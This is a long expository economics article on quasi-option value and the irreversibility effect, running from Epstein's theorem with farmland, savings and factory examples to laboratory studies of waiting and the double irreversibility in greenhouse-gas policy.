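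Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, identified flaws in the proof, and the journal that had published Fisher's article ran their note in 2005. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from delaying when no news is coming. For the wild land, the postponement value is V*(0) − V(1) = 5 − 10 = −5. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 15 gives the correct Dixit–Pindyck value of 10. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, Fisher conceded in a reply that the two values are equal only in special cases.

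Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, thought that both sides had considered only some of the cases. Mensink and Requate had assumed that a planner who expected no news would act at once. If that planner would also wait, as in the top row of the table above, Fisher's subtraction is valid and gives 15. Even then, the result depends on what counts as not investing, and the option value in that row is 20 when measured against never developing, as Dixit and Pindyck do.

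The names are still easy to confuse. The OECD's chapter on quasi-option value cites Traeger for the distinction, but then defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving permanently, whichever is higher. When waiting is the best choice, this difference is the Dixit–Pindyck value.

Fisher also offered an intuitive reason for treating the two as one. Fisher argued that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker will learn, and that information has value only because the decision-maker can postpone. The second claim is right, as the covenant shows, but the first fails if everyone already knows that conditions will improve. Suppose that a road will open in the second period and cut construction costs at the site with a first payoff of −5. The planner already knows about the road, so has nothing to learn from it. Developing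 now and never developing are both worth 0, while developing later is worth 5. The planner therefore has a reason to postpone that doesn't depend on learning, although in most of these examples it is small or outweighed by the cost of delay.

### Flexibility when future tastes are unknown

Another argument for two separate incentives comes from the theory of choice between menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. A person has a preference for flexibility if they always like a set at least as much as any smaller set inside it. Such a person may strictly prefer two sets combined to either set alone.

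Suppose someone booking a restaurant for next Saturday will want either fish or steak, with equal probability, and that the dish they want will be worth 10 to them and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 7 on average, while one that serves both is worth 10. The diner therefore has a good reason to keep both dishes available, even though they expect no report or forecast and the facts about the restaurants are settled.

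But the diner does expect to learn what they will feel like eating. If they had to order when booking, the larger menu would be worth 7, the same as either smaller one. The gain of 3 depends on both having an open menu and learning their taste before ordering, just as the 15 did for the wild land. The formula is also the same, with tastes in place of signals. The value of a menu is the average, over possible tastes, of the value of the best item for each taste.

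In the later paper *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the decision-maker explicitly "expects to learn" her taste before choosing from the menu. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014) characterises a greater preference for flexibility as a "dilation" of beliefs about future tastes, roughly meaning that the beliefs are more spread out. A more informative signal spreads out the probabilities that a person will hold after seeing it in much the same way.

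Learning may not account for every preference for flexibility. Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies, as *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) recounts. A person who cannot list what might happen may still want to keep options open. Bayes' rule is little help to that person, because it needs a list of possibilities with probabilities. They are still learning in the ordinary sense, though, because they will find out what has happened before they choose.

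The other reason is that nobody can observe the possible tastes directly. Economists infer them from choices between menus, and Dekel and colleagues had to enrich the menus in Kreps's model before those choices determined a unique set of tastes. A formula that fits someone's choices does not prove that they expect to learn anything. The same average of best items can describe an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goal when the agent has nothing left to learn.

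Unknown tastes can also make flexibility harmful. Someone who expects to give in to temptation may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. This diner does not trust their later choice, so one of the conditions of Good's theorem fails too.

### Wanting early news for its own sake

Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, put flexibility and the timing of news into one model. Chance selects a menu, and the person chooses from it. In the early version, the person learns which menu they have before choosing, while in the late version they plan a choice in advance for every menu they might get. Both versions allow the same final outcomes, so learning the menu early doesn't help the person choose.

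The model has separate conditions for liking larger menus and for liking early news. A person can value a longer menu without caring when the news arrives, or want the news early but value a menu no more than its best item. At first sight, this is good evidence for two incentives.

Ergin and Sarver illustrate the preference for early news with a system that matches two students to two schools, A and B. The first student has priority at A and the second at B. If the second student ranks A first, the first student gets whichever school they rank higher. If the second student ranks B first, the first student gets A regardless of their own ranking. Ranking the schools honestly is the best policy in both cases, so in a standard model the first student gains nothing from knowing the other's ranking in advance. They may still want to know it, because they could look for a house near the school they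 will attend, or avoid the effort of comparing the schools if they will get A anyway.

Both reasons involve a further decision that an economist looking only at the rankings would miss. The paper's main theorem generalises this by showing that anyone who likes early news, likes larger menus and meets some technical conditions behaves as if they take a "hidden action" after the first news arrives and before the rest does. This weakens the evidence for a separate incentive, because the early news is useful for a decision that the observer can't see, and the value comes from combining the news with a choice that is still open.

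On this reading, Kreps's flexibility and Ergin and Sarver's early news both belong in the cell of the table that is worth 20. The clearest example of flexibility without learning is the road, where the planner already knows that building later will be better. Feelings may be an exception in the opposite case, learning without flexibility, because a person might want news early just to be less anxious. Ergin and Sarver can describe that relief as a hidden action only by stretching the word "action".

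### Waiting in the laboratory

*Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) tested whether people wait as long as is optimal in these models. Subjects watched the value V of an investment move up and down at random, with a tendency to rise. They could invest at any moment at a fixed cost C, for a net payoff of V − C. The opportunity could vanish without warning before they invested, in which case they received nothing.

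The best policy is to invest when the value V first reaches (1 + w*) × C, where C is the cost. The premium w* depends on how fast the value tends to rise, how much it fluctuates and how likely the opportunity is to vanish. For example, with a cost of 10 and a premium of 0.5, a subject should wait until the value reaches 15, even though investing at 11 would make a profit. The experiment had one treatment with a low premium, two with medium premiums and one with a high premium. Its 69 subjects each played 80 rounds.

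On average, subjects in the low-premium treatment invested at close to the optimal value. In the other three treatments they invested too early, although those with higher premiums waited for higher values, as the theory predicts. By the last 20 rounds, their investment values had moved towards the optimum. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007) reported in the working-paper version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, that subjects reacted too little to differences in how much the value fluctuated and in how likely the opportunity was to vanish. Subjects adjusted reliably after losing by investing too early. Their reactions to missing an opportunity varied more from person to person but were stronger on average.

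Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) report that participants performed poorly at the start, then learned "intuitive heuristics". The early rounds are probably the better guide to decisions about land, since a planner decides about a particular forest once and gets no practice. In an earlier experiment by Yavas and Sirmans, 114 students also tended to invest too early.

The design does not separate flexibility from learning, so the premium combines the two. A value that tends to rise gives subjects a reason to wait even if it never fluctuates, much as the road did for the planner. Fluctuations give them a reason to watch the value before investing. The weak response to fluctuations suggests that subjects handled the learning part less well, but a direct test would need to compare a group that could invest later without seeing the value move with a group that could watch it.

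There seems to be no direct replication. A follow-up, *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008), studies a different problem, in which several investors compete for a single opportunity and the first to take it gets everything. This gives each investor a new reason to hurry, because a rival may take the opportunity while the others are still learning.

Survey evidence suggests the opposite of the early rounds of the laboratory study. The OECD describes a 2008 survey by Corrigan and colleagues about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The survey estimated how much compensation people would need to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more about what the improvement was worth to them. The estimate was more than 75 per cent of people's average willingness to pay for the improvement. That would make the chance to learn a very large part of the decision, but the survey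 had only 158 respondents, and they were not spending their own money.

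## Farmland, highways and savings: Epstein's condition

If a planner must develop a whole tract of wild land or none of it, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting. But most initial choices are a matter of degree, such as how much land a planner clears or how much of its money a household spends. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that, for choices like these, the prospect of better information can lead people to keep more options open, keep fewer open, or make no difference.

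### From all or nothing to a matter of degree

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, starts with the all-or-nothing case. As the wild-land example showed, a planner who has developed the whole tract gains nothing from learning, so a better signal can raise only the value of waiting. A planner who would wait for a poor signal would therefore wait for a better one too. Epstein calls the result "trivial to derive" and includes it mainly for comparison with the harder cases.

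The argument fails when the planner can develop part of the tract, because learning then adds value to nearly every first choice. In the wild-land example, a planner who has developed a share d₁ gains 15 × (1 − d₁) from learning, which is 15 if the whole tract is still wild and 7.5 if half of it is. Learning favours less development here because the gain shrinks as the developed share rises.

De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, builds on work by the economists Jones and Ostroy to explain how expecting better information changes a person's first choice. A person who expects better information maximises the same total as a person who doesn't, plus the gain from that information. If the gain always falls as the first choice rises, the person expecting it makes a lower first choice, and if the gain always rises, they make a higher one. A gain that is the same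 for every first choice has no effect on that choice, however large the gain is.

### The theorem and its proof

Epstein's theorem uses the best expected payoff a person can get after a first choice x₁ if they then hold a belief b about the unknown fact z:

J(x₁, b) = B₁(x₁) + max over x₂ in C(x₁) of E[ B₂(x₁, x₂, z) ], with probabilities taken from b

The marginal value of x₁ is the rate at which J rises as x₁ increases. If x₁ is the amount of land left unpaved, for example, it is the value of leaving one more hectare unpaved. This value usually depends on b, and the theorem concerns whether it is convex or concave in b. A function of belief is convex if its average over any two beliefs is never below its value at the average belief, and concave if its average is never above that value. A linear function is both convex and concave.

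Epstein proved the following about replacing one signal with a more informative one:

- If the marginal value of x₁ is convex in b, the best first choice rises or stays the same.
- If it is concave in b, the best first choice falls or stays the same.
- If it is neither, the direction depends on the signal. Epstein shows that one can then find a signal and two less informative ones such that switching to the first of these raises the best choice and switching to the second lowers it.

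The proof uses Blackwell's ordering in a slightly different form. Each belief a garbled signal produces is an average of the beliefs the original signal would have produced. The tree surveyor's verdict moved the owner's probability of a sound oak to 3/4 or 1/4, while the neighbour's garbled version moved it only to 5/8 or 3/8. The 5/8 is an average of 3/4 and 1/4, with three times as much weight on 3/4. Because a more informative signal spreads beliefs further apart, the average of any convex function of belief is at least as high under that signal as under a garbled version of it.

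Let x* be the best first choice for a person who expects the better signal. The marginal value at x* must average zero over the beliefs that signal may produce, or the person could gain by choosing slightly more or less. If the marginal value is convex, its average over the worse signal's beliefs is zero or below. A person who expects the worse signal then gains nothing by going above x*, so their best first choice is x* or lower. If the marginal value is concave, that average is zero or above, and their best first choice is x* or higher.

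The proof assumes a single best first choice and a marginal value that falls as x₁ rises. Narain and colleagues point out that irreversibility doesn't appear in the condition. The theorem gives the direction in which the first choice moves, but one still has to work out whether a higher x₁ leaves more or fewer choices open.

### Farmland and highways

In Epstein's first full example, a planner has one unit of farmland and can pave any part of it in the first period and more later, but cannot turn highway back into farmland. The share left unpaved is x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the later one, so x₂ cannot exceed x₁. The planner is unsure how valuable farms and highways will be later and will receive a signal before choosing x₂.

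Consider one more hectare left unpaved in the first period. If the news leads the planner to pave more land, the planner will pave this hectare too, so having left it adds nothing in the later period. If the planner would like more farmland than is left, the extra hectare is worth the expected difference between its value as farmland and its value as highway. Write D for that difference. The later marginal value of unpaved land is then

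max( 0, E[D] )

An expected value is a straight-line function of belief. The larger of zero and a straight line is flat up to some point and then rises, so it is convex. The first-period benefits do not depend on belief, so they do not affect the convexity. By the theorem, the planner paves less farmland when information is better.

Suppose that food will later be either scarce or plentiful, with equal probability. A unit of farmland will be worth 6 more than a unit of highway if food is scarce and 4 less if it is plentiful. If the planner's probability of scarcity is b, the later marginal value of unpaved land is the larger of 0 and 10b − 4. Paving a share h now brings a first-period gain of 4h − 2.5h², in which each extra unit of highway adds less because the planner builds the most useful roads first. The planner should keep paving until the gain from a little more highway, 4 − 5h, has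 fallen to the average later marginal value of unpaved land.

| Signal | Possible probabilities of scarcity | Average later value of unpaved land | Share paved now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| Right 55 times in 100 | 55% or 45% | 1 | 60% |
| Right three times in four | 75% or 25% | 1.75 | 45% |
| Never wrong | 100% or 0% | 3 | 20% |

The weak signal has no effect because the planner would respond the same way to either message. At 55 per cent or 45 per cent, farmland is worth more than highway on average, so the planner would keep all that remains. The marginal value stays on the straight part of the line, where its average over the two beliefs equals its value at the average belief. A signal that always led to more paving would also have no effect.

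Epstein uses the same reasoning to work out which losses of information matter. Suppose a signal has three equally likely messages, which lead to probabilities of scarcity of 80, 60 and 10 per cent. The later value of unpaved land is 4, 2 or 0, which averages 2, so the planner paves 40 per cent. If a clerk merges the first two messages, the merged message implies a 70 per cent probability of scarcity, the average value is still 2, and the planner still paves 40 per cent. If the clerk merges the second and third messages instead, the planner can no longer tell news that favours keeping farmland from news that favours paving it. The average value falls to about 1.33 and the share paved rises to about 53 per cent.

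Ordering equipment has the same structure. In Epstein's version, a firm can order machines now, or wait until it knows more about prices and order them at a higher cost, but it cannot cancel an order. An extra machine ordered now is worth what the firm expects to earn from it, up to the later cost of a machine, since the firm could buy one then instead. The marginal value of an early order is therefore the smaller of a constant and a straight line, which is concave, so better information leads the firm to order fewer machines early.

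Graham-Tomasi extends the farmland result to many periods and to resources that grow back, such as forests, if payoffs add up over time and better information does not depend on how much people extract. Here too, better information reduces early extraction only if some possible news would lead people to stop extracting and other news would not.

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, gave subjects a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision. Subjects who expected more information chose less irreversible first positions, which the researchers describe as strong support for Henry's 1974 result. The experiment tested Henry's kind of problem, for which theory gives a clear answer, so it is weaker evidence about how people behave in the cases that follow.

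### Saving for an uncertain return

The answer is different in Epstein's savings example. A person has a fixed sum to spend over three periods. In the first, they spend some and save the rest at a known return. Before the second, they receive a signal about the unknown return on an investment, then decide how much of their savings to spend and how much to invest. In the third, they spend whatever the investment has become.

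Spending is irreversible because money spent in the first period is not available later. Saving more always leaves more choices open, so judging by the farmland case alone, one would expect better information to raise saving.

Epstein measures the satisfaction from spending c in a period by c^(1−a)/(1−a), or by log c if a equals 1, where a is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The larger a is, the faster the value of an extra pound falls as spending rises, and the more the person wants to spend similar amounts in every period. Epstein found that better information raises first-period saving if a is below 1, lowers it if a is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if a equals 1.

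To see why, suppose that there is no discounting and that first-period savings earn nothing. After saving x₁, the person's best expected satisfaction from the two remaining periods works out as

A × x₁^(1−a) / (1−a), where A = [ 1 + (E[z^(1−a)])^(1/a) ]^a

Here z is the return on the investment, and A depends on the person's belief about it. The marginal value of saving is A × x₁^(−a). The expectation inside A is linear in belief, and the rest of the formula makes A convex in belief if a is below 1 and concave if a is above 1. The result then follows from Epstein's theorem.

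The same result also follows from the fact that free information never hurts. Better information cannot lower the average of A × x₁^(1−a)/(1−a). If a is below 1, the divisor is positive, so any improvement must come from a higher average A, which raises the marginal value of saving. If a is above 1, the divisor is negative, so any improvement must come from a lower average A, which lowers the marginal value of saving.

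Suppose that the investment is equally likely to halve or double the money, and that the person learns either nothing or the exact return before the second decision. For a = ½ and no information, A² is 2.125, so the person should save 2.125/3.125 of their money, or 68.0 per cent. With full information, A is the square root of 1.5 if the investment halves the money and the square root of 3 if it doubles it. The average of these is 1.478 and its square is 2.186, so the person should save 2.186/3.186, or 68.6 per cent.

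| a | Saved in the first period, no information | Saved in the first period, full information | Share of savings then invested if the return is poor | Share then invested if the return is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 68.0% | 68.6% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67.9% | 67.6% | 59% | 41% |

The last two columns apply to the person with full information. When a is ½, this person invests more if the return is good. When a is 2, they invest more if the return is poor, to avoid having too little to spend in the last period. When a is 1, they invest half regardless of what they learn, so the information has no value to them and gives them no reason to change their saving.

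For the other two savers, learning the return is worth as much as having 2.9 per cent more money at the start of the second period if a is ½, and 2.6 per cent more if a is 2. Better information therefore works like a higher return on savings, which affects saving in two ways. Each pound saved does more good, which is a reason to save more. But the person also needs to save less to be equally well off later, so they can spend more now. A referee suggested to Epstein that these were the "substitution" and "income" effects from the economics of prices. The first is larger when a is below 1, because such a person does not mind moving spending from one period to another. The second is larger when a is above 1.

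When a is 2, learning the return adds most to the satisfaction of a person who has saved little. For this person, learning partly replaces saving, and the prospect of it makes spending now less risky. They therefore keep fewer options open, even though they gain from the information. The changes in the table are less than one percentage point in either direction, but they show that the irreversibility effect is not a general rule.

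Epstein also compared learning sooner with having less uncertainty to begin with. Both help a person who dislikes risk. If the person will learn nothing before the second decision, reducing the original uncertainty moves saving in the same direction as better information does. If they will learn the return exactly, this is still true when a is ½ or more, but when a is below ½, reducing uncertainty can move saving in either direction. A finding about how risk affects saving therefore may not hold for learning.

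In this model, the number a measures how much a person dislikes risk, and its inverse, 1/a, measures how willing they are to move spending between periods. Narain and colleagues separated the two with a more general model of preferences and simulated saving with full information and with none. In the simulations, information lowered saving only when people were unwilling to move spending between periods, and it could do so whether their dislike of risk was strong or weak. This suggests that reluctance to move spending, not dislike of risk, reverses the effect.

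Narain and colleagues regard this exception as "somewhat special", because analysts of public projects normally just add up discounted benefits across periods. That reasoning is fair for a highway or a dam, but less convincing for household saving, where economists routinely use values of a above 1, or for any decision whose burden falls heavily on one generation.

### A factory and its workers

Epstein's last example is a firm that chooses its capital in the first period and can't change it later. The firm chooses its number of workers in the second period, after receiving a signal about the price of its product. Better information can lead the firm to buy more capital or less, depending on how its output responds to capital and labour.

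Suppose output is K^(1/4) × L^(1/2), where K is capital and L is labour, and the price will be either 1 or 3 with equal probability. A firm that knows the price before hiring makes a profit, before the cost of capital, proportional to the price squared times the square root of K. Without information, the firm hires for the average price of 2, so the price term is 4. With full information, the expected price term is the average of the squared prices, 1 and 9, which is 5. The best amount of capital is proportional to the square of this term, so it is 56 per cent higher with full information. Someone who thought of investing in capital as the irreversible action would have expected it to be lower.

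Narain and colleagues argue that this is still the irreversibility effect. They take the most flexible factory to be the one that gives the firm the widest range of outputs once it knows the price. In the example, a larger factory widens that range because each extra worker produces more in it. If labour can easily replace capital, a small factory gives the widest range, and better information does reduce capital. They prove that, for a standard family of production functions, better information always moves capital towards the most flexible level. They therefore define the irreversibility effect as the first choice being at least as close to the point of greatest flexibility when the signal is better.

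Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, draw a different lesson from similar cases. They look at the loss from a later mistake, meaning the gap between a person's payoff and the best they could have got had they known the facts. They argue that better information favours first choices that increase this loss, because a person who expects to make fewer mistakes has less reason to avoid large ones. A larger factory, for example, increases the loss from hiring the wrong number of workers. They conclude that, if a flexible position is one that leaves many later choices available at low cost, learning can favour less flexible positions.

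The two accounts agree about what the firm does but call it different things. Narain and colleagues' measure is reasonable for a firm, which cares about output and not about the number of workers for its own sake. But a larger factory leaves no more hiring decisions open than a small one, and the firm has spent more money that it can't recover. If the irreversibility effect means that people commit less when they expect to learn more, the effect doesn't hold here.

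### How widely the effect holds

In the farmland example, the first choice affects the later period only by limiting what the planner can do. Economists call payoffs of this kind separable. In the savings and factory examples, the first choice also changes what each later choice is worth. A saver's second-period spending, for instance, is what they saved earlier minus what they now invest. When payoffs are separable and have a single peak, and there is a strict limit on the later choice, better information always favours the first choice that limits the planner less.

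Even this result depends on treating irreversibility as a strict limit. In Salanié and Treich's version of Arrow and Fisher's problem, an owner cuts some of a forest now and some later, and cutting becomes gradually more costly as the owner nears the point where a strict limit would apply. If these costs rise more and more steeply near the limit, for instance in inverse proportion to the forest left standing, better information still reduces early cutting. If the costs are quadratic, better information has no effect on early cutting. With some other cost curves, an owner who expects better information cuts more now. This limitation is important because many real actions are costly, but not impossible, to undo.

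Salanié and Treich also give a general test that uses the payoffs themselves, whereas Epstein's condition requires solving the second-period problem first. Let U be the total payoff, let U₂ be the rate at which it changes with x₂, and let U₁₂ and U₂₂ be the rates at which U₂ itself changes with x₁ and x₂. There must be two quantities, d and M, that may depend on the choices but not on the unknown fact z, such that

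U₁₂ + d × U₂₂ = M × U₂ for every possible z

Here d is the rate at which the best second choice changes as the first choice rises. If such d and M exist, better information raises the first choice when M plus the rate at which d changes with x₂ is positive, and lowers it when that sum is negative. If they do not exist, the effect of better information has no fixed direction. For the saver, d is x₂/x₁ and M is −a/x₁, so the sum is (1 − a)/x₁, which changes sign at a = 1, as Epstein found.

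The equation has to hold for every z with the same d and M, and most payoffs fail it. Salanié and Treich call it "non-generic", meaning that a small, arbitrary change to a payoff that satisfies it will usually produce one that doesn't. Many of the payoffs economists like to use do satisfy it, such as those that are straight-line functions of an uncertain price. Salanié and Treich therefore warn that simulations can give a clear answer merely because the modeller picked a convenient formula. Several earlier results apply only to particular families of payoffs, including Gollier, Jullien and Treich's condition for greenhouse gas emissions, which concerns how "prudent" people are.

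Narain and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, partly because they ask a different question. They stress that several published conditions, including Epstein's, are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold in a particular problem even if the condition fails. Salanié and Treich ask when the effect holds for every signal and every starting belief, which makes Epstein's condition necessary as well. Justifying a general policy of keeping options open because people will learn something requires this stronger result, whereas someone who knows which study is coming can calculate its effect without either theorem. The final version of Narain and colleagues' paper, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), keeps the claim that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, along with the exception for people unwilling to move consumption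 between periods.

Payoffs with more than one peak cause a further difficulty, even when they are separable. Narain and colleagues discuss an example by Freixas and Laffont in which a planner picks a number x₂ that cannot exceed x₁. Two states are equally likely. The benefit is 2x₂ in one and 1 − cos x₂, which oscillates between 0 and 2, in the other. Without information, the planner always picks the highest number allowed. If the limit is 2π, the second benefit is at its minimum there, and learning the state would add 1 to the expected benefit. If the limit is 3π, the second benefit is at its maximum there, so the same choice is best in both states and learning adds nothing. Raising the limit from 2π to 3π therefore leaves more choices open but removes the value of learning.

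Narain and colleagues consider this an unusual problem, since economists normally assume benefits with a single peak. They also show that the effect can persist without a single peak if a rising line replaces the waves beyond 2π. But separate uses of land have no natural order, and their benefits need not have a single peak. In Albers and colleagues' small example for tropical forests, adding a third use cut the value of learning from 1.5 to 1.

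Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asked more generally which changes to a decision make a person value information more. The condition again involves convexity, since the gain from moving from the old decision to the new one must be a convex function of belief. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proved that every possible signal is worth at least as much in one decision as in another if and only if the first decision is equivalent to the second plus a separate one, with the two payoffs added together.

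The farmland example meets this requirement. Leaving one more hectare unpaved gives the planner the old problem plus a separate decision about whether to pave that hectare. An extra pound of savings also meets it if a is 1 or less, because the gain from that pound is then a convex function of belief. If a is above 1, the gain is concave, so it cannot be the value of a separate decision, and learning is worth less to someone who has saved more. Adding options to an existing decision, without a separate payoff, can raise or lower the value of information. Learning never makes an open option worth less, but it gives a reason to keep more options open only if it adds more value to the larger set of options than to the smaller one.

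## Greenhouse gas emissions: two irreversible choices that pull apart

The oak, the wild land and the farmland each involved one irreversible choice, so the cautious option was clear. A government deciding how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions faces two such choices. Some of the gas stays in the air more or less for good. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) cites an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit will remain there for several thousand years. But money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to get back. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, describes large investments in low-emission technology as irreversible, and says they could become "stranded" assets if expectations about climate science or policy turn out to be wrong.

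A government that expects to learn how harmful warming is has one reason to emit less now and another to spend less now on cutting emissions, so advice to avoid irreversible actions doesn't settle how much it should cut now. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, developed the theory of this tension. In Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, the first reason favours a stricter policy sooner and the second a laxer policy later.

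### Two constraints in one model

A small model shows when each kind of irreversibility matters. A government chooses emissions e₁ in the first period and e₂ in the second. Emitting e in either period brings a benefit of 10e − e²/2, so a government that ignored climate damage would emit 10 each time. Each further unit it cuts below 10 reduces the benefit by more than the last. None of the gas decays, so the final stock is e₁ + e₂. The damage is z × (e₁ + e₂)²/2, where z is unknown and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

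A government that will learn nothing should emit 5 in each period. An extra unit would then bring a benefit of 5 and expected damage of ½ × 10 = 5. A government that will learn z before the second period should emit 6 in the first, then 10 if warming is harmless and 2 if it is not. An extra unit emitted in the first period then does damage of 0 or 8, and the average of 4 equals its benefit. Learning makes early emissions less harmful on average because the government will emit less later if warming is harmful.

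So far the government can undo everything. Now suppose that it faces one or both of these limits:

- It cannot take gas out of the air, so e₂ cannot be less than 0.
- It cannot undo abatement, the work of cutting emissions, because a plant built for the purpose goes on cutting them. In the form that Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, attribute to Kolstad, later cuts must be at least as large as earlier ones, so e₂ cannot exceed e₁.

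With these numbers the limit on gas makes no difference, because the government wants to emit 2 even after bad news. The limit on abatement does matter, because after good news the government wants to emit 10 and can't. Each unit it cuts early may force it to cut a second unit later, so it should cut less and emit 7.1.

In the bottom row of the table, z is 5 with a probability of 10 per cent and 0 otherwise, so the average is still ½ but the danger is rarer and more severe.

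| Best first-period emissions | No learning | Learning, nothing irreversible | Learning, gas irreversible | Learning, abatement irreversible | Learning, both irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of moderate harm | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Small chance of severe harm | 5 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 7.9 |

In the bottom row, the government would want to remove gas from the air after bad news. Because it can't, it emits 6.7 in the first period instead of 8.5. That is still more than the 5 it would emit if it expected no news, so the irreversibility effect does not hold in any of these cases.

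It does hold if being unable to remove gas would constrain the government even without news. Suppose clean energy will be cheap by the second period, so that emitting e₂ then brings a benefit of only 4e₂ − e₂²/2. Let z be ½ with 90 per cent probability and 5.5 otherwise, so that its average is 1. A government that expects no news should emit 5 now and nothing later, and would remove some gas if it could. One that will learn z should emit 4.8 now. If removing gas were possible, learning would instead raise first-period emissions from 5.3 to 6.1.

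In this model, learning cannot raise early emissions if a government that expects no news would end up with e₂ = 0. Without news, the damaging stock is e₁ alone. With news, the stock is still e₁ after a bad report, but it is larger after a mild one because the government then emits more. An early unit therefore does at least as much expected damage as it would without news.

If clean energy becomes cheap, the government will never want to emit more later than it does now, so it won't matter that abatement can't be undone. Cheap ways of removing greenhouse gases would instead make emissions reversible, leaving abatement as the spending the government might regret. Whether expected learning favors more or less abatement now therefore depends largely on which constraint is likely to bind.

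### What Kolstad and the Ulphs found

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. The model above also fails both. As the expected value of z rises, the expected damage from an early unit of gas follows a concave curve until e₂ reaches 0 and then a steeper straight line, so the function is neither convex nor concave.

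Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for learning to lower present emissions. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to Maddison's empirical model of global warming. In this model, for most parameter values, a government should abate less now if it expects better information about damages. According to Narain and Fisher, the Ulphs' condition no longer guaranteed lower emissions once the model was extended to many periods, and learning raised emissions even though they were irreversible.

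Times Higher Education reported this as a finding that cutting emissions would be economically damaging. That goes well beyond the abstract's comparison of a government that expects to learn with one that does not. The government that expects to learn may abate less than the other and still have good reason to abate a great deal, just as the government in the table emits 6 rather than 10.

*Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (Kolstad 1996) included both kinds of irreversibility in a numerical model. According to Narain and Fisher's summary, irreversible capital lowered investment in abatement, but the irreversible accumulation of greenhouse gases did not raise it.

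Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, attribute part of this to how irreversibility was defined. Kolstad and the Ulphs both treated gas as irreversible if emissions could not be negative. In a long-run steady state, emissions only replace the gas that decays, so they are never negative and the limit never binds. It can bind before then if a government inherits a large stock of gas or wants to reduce it drastically. Gollier and colleagues also thought it unlikely that people would ever want negative emissions.

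Narain and Fisher prefer to call a greenhouse gas irreversible if it hardly decays. In their model, slower decay leads people to consume less and invest more in abatement, because each tonne does harm for longer. They also object to Kolstad's use of durability to measure the irreversibility of capital, since an owner might easily sell a durable machine. They instead call capital irreversible if nobody can turn it back into consumption, and under that definition irreversibility has no effect on long-run investment.

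These results are about persistence, not quasi-option value. The people in the 1999 model cannot act on new information, and slow decay would be a reason to cut emissions even if everyone knew exactly how harmful emissions were. The simulations in the 1998 paper do allow learning. In them, irreversible capital lowered investment in abatement and irreversible gas accumulation raised it, so the results differ from Kolstad's on the second effect.

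### Prudence and the precautionary principle

Many environmental agreements include a precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and colleagues turned this into a question about learning by asking when a society that expects scientific progress should do at least as much prevention now as one that faces the same risk but does not expect progress.

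In the model, people consume a good that may prove harmful. Each unit consumed in the second period brings a benefit of 1 but does an unknown amount of harm x. A share δ of first-period consumption c₁ does the same harm per unit in the second period, so the second-period payoff is c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂). The answer depends on two features of v, the satisfaction people get from this payoff.

Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra pound falls as a person gets richer. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a person wants to save when the future becomes riskier. Better science should lead people to consume less of the harmful good now only if P is greater than 2A.

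The saver's utility function, v = c^(1−a)/(1−a), has first three derivatives c^(−a), −a × c^(−a−1) and a(a + 1) × c^(−a−2). Dividing gives A = a/c and P = (a + 1)/c, so the condition that P exceeds 2A holds only if a + 1 exceeds 2a, that is, only if a is below 1.

| a | 2A | P | Effect of better science on early consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1/c | 1.5/c | Lowers it |
| 1 | 2/c | 2/c | None |
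| 2 | 4/c | 3/c | Raises it |

The dividing line is the same one Epstein found for saving, because avoiding harm is a way of saving. Suppose people have 100 of other income in the second period, as in Gollier and colleagues' numerical example. First-period consumption leaves them with W = 100 − δc₁ before they choose anything else. The best total exposure to the harmful good is proportional to W, so their best expected satisfaction is G × W^(1−a)/(1−a), where G depends only on their beliefs about x. The saver's formula has the same form, with savings in place of W, so the argument about saving applies here too.

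Gollier and colleagues describe two opposing effects. Better information will make people richer on average, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. The strength of this effect depends on A. But people will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad news. Seen from today, this makes their future consumption more variable, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now. The strength of this effect depends on P.

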